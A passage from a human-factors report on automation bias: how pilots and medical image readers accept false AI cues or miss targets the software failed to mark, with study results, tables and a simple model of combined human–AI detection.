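If a display shows the recognition program's confidence in each cue, the pilot can reserve careful checking for the doubtful ones. For example, the program may assign very high confidence to a hangar in clear view and low confidence to another behind trees. A pilot who is given only the program's average reliability can't tell from that figure which cues to doubt.

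Suppose, for example, that an 83% valid system marks two-thirds of its cues as "high confidence", and that 95% of these are right. The remaining third are "low confidence", and 60% of them are right. For a pilot with a $d'$ of 1.35 who uses the labels perfectly, the model gives these results:

| What the pilot sees | Right cues accepted | Wrong cues accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label, with the average validity known | 97% | 70% |
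| "High confidence" | Over 99% | 93% |
| "Low confidence" | 84% | 35% |
| All labelled cues together | 96% | 47% |

The confidence labels cut the acceptance of wrong cues by about a third and have almost no downside when the cue is right. But a pilot would be even more likely to accept a wrong cue marked "high confidence", such as one that mistakes one hangar for another. The labels therefore help only if the system tends to report low confidence when it is wrong.

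Results with the aid in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* and with the three-level traffic alert suggest that people may also get less from the labels than the model assumes. Pilots would need to be able to read a label quickly and know clearly what to do differently when it was low.

Labels are more promising for ground targets than the result with the marked traffic predictor suggests, because a pilot who doubts a highlighted hangar can check the next one if there is time.

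### What protection costs

In the 2023 experiment, the cue that was easier to reject was also less useful when it was correct. At the cue validity the researchers tested, the two effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. Across trials with right and wrong cues, students were correct about 76% of the time with the arrow and 74% with the icon.

The arrow would be the more accurate choice when more than about 77% of cues were right, and the icon would be better below that, assuming people respond to each type of cue the same way regardless of how often it is right. The arrow therefore suits a reliable system better, even though the system's rare errors are harder to catch with it.

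The choice between the icon and the arrow also depends on how harmful an error would be. With 17% of cues wrong, the icon becomes the better choice if an error under a wrong cue is more than 1.5 times as bad as an error under a right one. This comparison ignores time, and students took about 15 seconds longer with the icon than with the arrow. A pilot with eight to ten seconds to find a hangar doesn't have that extra time, however serious a mistake would be, but an analyst studying a photograph of the same hangar before the mission probably does.

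A display could try to avoid the trade-off by combining a pointer with a picture. The pointer would shorten the search, and the picture would help the person check what it led to. Warden included such pairs in her headset experiment, with these results when the cues were perfect:

| Pointer | Alone | With a picture of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Local arrow | 5.7 s, 7.1% errors | 5.1 s, 3.0% errors |
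| Highlight | 5.0 s, 4.5% errors | 5.4 s, 4.2% errors |
| Guidance line | 2.9 s, 1.6% errors | 3.1 s, 1.5% errors |

The picture added little or no time, so the delay with the icon alone seems to come mostly from having to search without a location. But Warden left these pairs out of her analysis of wrong cues, so her dissertation doesn't show whether the picture helped people catch the errors. Her students also used the pairs in the imperfect set, so the data to begin answering that question should already exist.

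The picture would also have to come from the mission briefing or another source that doesn't share the pointer's errors. If the recognition program supplied the picture, it might show the same wrong hangar that the pointer had marked, and the pilot would see no mismatch.

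## Do people follow wrong cues from AI systems in the same way?

Doctors who read medical images with AI support also follow wrong marks, but how often depends heavily on the reader and the type of error. Experienced readers rejected false marks fairly well in several recent studies. But in a study where the software missed some of the cancers, they found only 39% of those cancers with AI, compared with 71% when they read the same images without it.

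Medical imaging is a good comparison for target cueing because in both, a trained person searches a cluttered scene for something that may not be there, and software marks a possible location. Several imaging studies also had people read the same images with and without the marks.

### Accepting a false mark, or missing an unmarked lesion

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on medical images. A reader who accepts a false mark, such as a box around two overlapping ribs that look like a tumour, may send a healthy patient for more tests. Conejo's pilots made the same error when they chose a highlighted foil. A reader can also overlook a lesion that the software didn't mark, either because they take the lack of a mark to mean the image is clear or because a mark elsewhere draws their attention.

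A wrong mark can affect how people judge what they find, as well as how they search. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who had found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when an incorrect mark was present. The same laboratory has seen this effect in only some of its experiments.

Most marks from early CAD software were wrong. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required radiologists to interpret each digital mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) before seeing the marks. Even so, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which wrong marks made readers miss cancers they had correctly identified unaided.

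Readers in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* were more likely to recall a woman for further tests if the software had marked her mammogram, even when it was normal. But the marks may not have caused the recalls, since unusual tissue can look suspicious to both the software and the reader.

A well-known 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested wrong advice about how to classify an image, not where to look. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very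 experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice.

A wrong grade also gives the reader no particular spot to inspect, but adding a location doesn't necessarily help. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which a simulated AI tool diagnosed chest X-rays and explained each diagnosis in one of two ways. A "local" explanation drew a box on the X-ray, as examples from the Radiological Society of North America show. A "global" one compared the X-ray with a typical case. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

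### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers deliberately included many of its errors.

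| Cases | Measure (median reader) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Cancers found | 71% | 39% |
| 14 normal mammograms with false marks | Correctly judged normal | 21% | 39% |

When the AI missed a cancer, readers missed about 45% of the cancers they would have found alone (32 / 71). This drop of 32 percentage points is close to the one that wrong highlights seem to have caused among Conejo's pilots, but here the readers overlooked cancers that the software had failed to mark.

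Surprisingly, the false marks seem to have helped. Without AI, readers had wrongly recalled about four in five of these normal mammograms. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests one reason. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or the readers may have dropped a suspicion about a place the AI hadn't marked. Either way, relying on the AI would have helped them in this case.

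The order of the readings could also explain both rows of the table, because every reader worked without AI first and with it second. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more normal mammograms, whatever the AI displayed. We can test this with the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, because general reluctance should have lowered detection of those too.

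Eye tracking gives some evidence that the AI's errors changed how people searched. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that correct AI suggestions did not alter fixations (pauses of the gaze on one place). On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers. Where the readers looked probably mattered more, and the average rate doesn't measure that.

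Trusting an unmarked mammogram is also much safer in ordinary screening than it was in Taib and colleagues' test, where 14 of the 20 negative AI results were wrong. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe uses 0.4% as the share of women screened in North America who have breast cancer. At that rate, if an AI system missed one in five cancers, fewer than one in 1,000 of the mammograms it cleared would show a cancer that it had missed. Readers who trusted negative results as much as is reasonable in ordinary screening would have done badly in the test.

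### Boxes in the wrong place

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the pilot experiments because some of the boxes drawn on its X-rays marked the wrong place while a real lesion was visible elsewhere. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 contained a single nodule or mass. The researchers told them that an AI system with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity had drawn the boxes. In fact, the correct boxes came from the dataset's labels, and a radiologist had placed the false ones on lookalikes such as nipple shadows. The participants read every image first with the boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them.

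Each cell gives the number of X-rays that the radiologist judged correctly, first without the boxes and then with them:

| X-rays | Number | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion correctly boxed | 96 | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Lesion, no box | 12 | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
| Lesion, box somewhere else | 12 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| No lesion, false box | 12 | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
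| No lesion, no box | 48 | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |
| All | 180 | 138 → 143 | 133 → 146 | 130 → 147 |

(The row for boxes somewhere else follows by subtraction from each radiologist's overall detection rate.)

Radiologist 2 came close to copying the boxes. This reader was right on 142 of the 144 X-rays where the display was right, but on only 4 of the 36 where it was wrong. On X-rays without a lesion, Radiologist 2 accepted 8 of the 12 false boxes, while the other two radiologists accepted one each.

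Following the boxes still raised Radiologist 2's overall accuracy from 74% to 81%, about the same as the accuracy of the boxes themselves. If all errors were equally bad, this would be a reasonable strategy for a reader who couldn't tell good boxes from bad ones. But Radiologist 3 gained even more, finding many more of the correctly boxed lesions and getting as many of the 36 wrongly marked X-rays right as before. People can therefore benefit from a fairly reliable cue without following its errors, though three readers are far too few to show how many people can do this.

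One reader accounted for the entire drop in accuracy on the X-rays with a misplaced box. The average across the three readers fell from 58% to 42%, which on its own could suggest that all of them had become somewhat worse.

With the boxes switched on, Radiologist 1 wrongly reported lesions on 13 of the 48 clear X-rays that had no box, compared with 3 in the later session. This difference can't come from boxes directing the reader's gaze, because these X-rays had none. The boxes may have made this reader more ready to see lesions everywhere, or the reader may have become stricter about reporting lesions the second time.

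The eye-tracking results cover only the correctly boxed lesions. With the boxes, the radiologists' gaze reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image and their gaze covered more of the lungs. This is the opposite of attentional tunnelling. The fixed order could also explain it, since people may hurry through images they have already seen. By contrast, mammogram readers in a study led by Jessie Gommers spent more time on areas that the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

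Radiologist 2 spent about five seconds on a typical correctly boxed image, while the others spent 13 to 15. Radiologist 2 was slightly faster without the boxes, so the boxes did not cause this speed.

### Experience and false marks

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a fixed order. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans. In the first session, they read half of the scans with AI and half without, and in the second session they swapped. Ten scans had at least one false AI mark, on a harmless feature such as a loop in a vessel. These false marks were plausible, since even without AI, readers were certain only about 60% of the time that there was no aneurysm at these places.

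| Readers (three in each group) | Real aneurysms found without AI | Falsely marked places rated "certainly not present", without AI | The same places, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 69% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| General radiologists | 97% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Neuroradiologists | 94% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false marks influenced the trainees but had no visible effect on the neuroradiologists' average. The trainees also recommended a follow-up scan at 21 of the 30 places instead of 9. Correct marks greatly improved the trainees' detection of real aneurysms, to 100%.

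The trainees were worse at the task overall, which fits the idea that people rely on a cue more when they do badly without it. But without AI, they had been as sure as the specialists that the falsely marked places were harmless, so the marks seem to have changed their minds about places they hadn't especially doubted. This fits Lee and Moray's idea that reliance depends on how much people trust an aid compared with themselves, because a trainee may give up a confident judgment that a specialist would defend.

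The procedure also encouraged readers to trust the AI. Kim and colleagues first showed them five correctly marked scans, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The researchers didn't test what happened when the AI missed an aneurysm, though many readers said they trusted it not to miss any.

Together with the mammography results, this suggests that experience protects people better against false marks than against missing ones. An expert who looks at a marked place can recognise a harmless loop, but that skill doesn't help with an unmarked lesion the expert doesn't look at closely.

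Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for an AI finding they doubted, because ignoring it could have legal consequences. This reason for following marks hasn't come up in the pilot experiments. Someone with that worry would follow a wrong cue even if they trusted the AI exactly as much as its accuracy warranted.

### Gaze drawn by false boxes

Colonoscopy is more like flying than reading an X-ray is, because the doctor steers a camera while searching a moving scene. Luo, Zhu and colleagues tracked the eyes of nine senior doctors during 42 live procedures in which an AI system drew boxes around suspected lesions (*Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, 2026). The system drew 817 false boxes, about 19 per procedure, compared with 60 periods in which a real lesion was in view.

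False boxes attracted the doctors' gaze 65% of the time in live procedures and 49% of the time in a separate experiment with recorded videos. In the live procedures, a typical false box was visible for about a quarter of a second and occupied the doctor's attention for 1.1 seconds.

These rates overstate the effect. Luo and colleagues counted gaze as attracted if, within half a second of the box appearing, it moved closer to the box for at least a tenth of a second. People's eyes move constantly when they search, and nearly half of those movements would bring their gaze closer to any given spot by chance. The video experiment provides better evidence because the same doctors also watched the clips without boxes. Their gaze came closer to the box's location when the box was shown, so the boxes did attract their gaze to some extent.

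Even at face value, the measurements show that false boxes took up little of the doctor's time. In each procedure, the doctor looked at about 13 false boxes for a total of roughly 14 seconds, out of the seven minutes spent withdrawing the camera and searching. The measurements also don't show whether anyone mistook a false box for a lesion. Posner's experiments would predict a brief glance at a false box, which would be harmless if the doctor then dismissed it.

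### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

People seem to follow wrong advice even when they don't believe it comes from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate whichever label it had.

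Some readers of medical scans challenge AI systems more than they challenge colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed an opinion from either an AI system or a human colleague. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader than with a human (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI made more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

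These results are evidence against the idea that people make wrong choices because they defer to computers more than to other people. But the results concern diagnoses and opinions, and a bright box on an image can also attract attention in a way that a written opinion can't.

### Is a person a good safeguard when the search is hard?

A person can check a false mark by inspecting one place, but to catch a missing mark they have to search the whole scene as if they had no aid. So human oversight seems to protect least against an AI system's misses when the search is hardest, which is also when people most need the aid. None of these studies set out to test this inference.

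Suppose the AI finds a share $s$ of the targets and the person finds a share $m$ of those it misses. Assuming the person accepts every correct mark, together they find

$$s + (1-s)m$$

If the AI finds 90% of the targets ($s = 0.9$) and the person finds 80% of the ones it misses ($m = 0.8$), together they find 98%. But if the AI misses mainly the targets that are hard for everyone, the person might find only 30% of those ($m = 0.3$). Together they then find 93%, hardly better than the 90% the AI finds alone.

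The strongest evidence that people and AI can fail on the same cases comes from diagnosis, not search. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Without AI, the pathologists had been wrong about 17% of the time overall, but they had been wrong in at least 81 (68%) of the 120 instances where the AI was wrong.

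People can agree with an AI's wrong answer without having followed it. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer 93 times, but they had been right before seeing it in only 12 of those cases, so the number of matches alone can overstate automation bias. Still, at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses had been correct without AI, so the pathologists abandoned at least 31% of those correct diagnoses for the AI's wrong answer.

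*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* supports the distinction between false and missing marks. AI systems looking for bleeding inside the skull raised 293 false alarms, while radiologists who could see the AI's results made 4 false diagnoses. The systems also missed 45 bleeds, and the radiologists missed 12. So the radiologists rejected at least 98% of the false alarms but may have caught as few as 73% of the misses. The study had no readings by radiologists working without AI, so it can't show whether the AI caused any of their errors.

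Taib and colleagues' results fit the inference less well. Their readers found 71% of the missed cancers when they worked alone, so the search was feasible, but they found only 39% with AI. The difficulty of a search limits how many errors a person can catch, but people can catch far fewer than that if they don't search as they would alone.

People also seem more likely to follow false marks when the marked object is hard to judge. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study in which an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias grew as advice became harder to verify.

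When checking is easy, people can benefit even from very unreliable marks. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors reviewed video from a swallowed camera on which an AI had drawn boxes, 63% of them false. Among patients with suspected bleeding, doctors found 98% of the important lesions with the boxes and 83% without them. About the same proportion of Conejo's highlighted targets were wrong, and her pilots did much worse with wrong highlights. But her pilots had to accept or reject one highlighted object while flying, whereas a doctor can stop the video, look at a box for as long as needed and dismiss it without having to choose something else.

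*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that when most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. This is little evidence either way about whether people follow wrong cues, because it leaves out every case in which the AI was wrong and most of the radiologists agreed with it.

### What carries over to the cockpit

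AI systems could give pilots the same kind of mark, for example by drawing a box around a runway or another aircraft in a camera image. Pilots would face the same two errors, but under different conditions.

Cue validity would depend on how rare the target is. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, an AI system with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity will be right on only one in nine of the scans it flags, though their figures give about one in ten. Software that searches a mostly empty sky for traffic could have the same problem, and pilots would soon learn to expect false boxes. Software that looks for a runway near an airport would be right far more often, but its rare errors would be harder to catch because pilots would have little reason to expect them.

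Pilots also have much less time than people reading medical images. Kim and colleagues' readers spent more than two minutes on each scan even with AI, and Taib and colleagues' readers took about half a minute for each mammogram. A combat pilot may have eight to ten seconds while also flying the aircraft. The FDA's old requirement to read the image before seeing the marks would protect against missed targets, because the marks couldn't influence the first search. But a pilot on a fast approach can't search the scene twice, and having final authority over the decision doesn't give the pilot time to check it.

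Radiologists and pilots both get poor feedback, especially about misses. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that radiologists in clinical trials don't learn about the abnormalities they overlook unless a mass appears on a later scan or the woman develops symptoms. Likewise, a pilot may never learn about an aircraft that both the pilot and the software missed if it passed at a safe distance.

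The biggest difference may be the chance to check the cue. Radiologists have the original image on the screen, and an interface can encourage them to look at it again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 clinicians and medical students judge chest X-rays with an AI recommendation that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants could open a card that said where to look on the X-ray and what to look for. When the recommendation was wrong, these participants looked back and forth between the AI's output and the X-ray more often, and spent longer looking at the X-ray.

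A similar prompt could help a pilot only if the evidence were visible from the cockpit. On a clear day, a pilot can look up and see whether there is a runway where the box is drawn. In haze or at night, the box would save more searching, but the pilot might see too little outside to tell whether it was in the right place.
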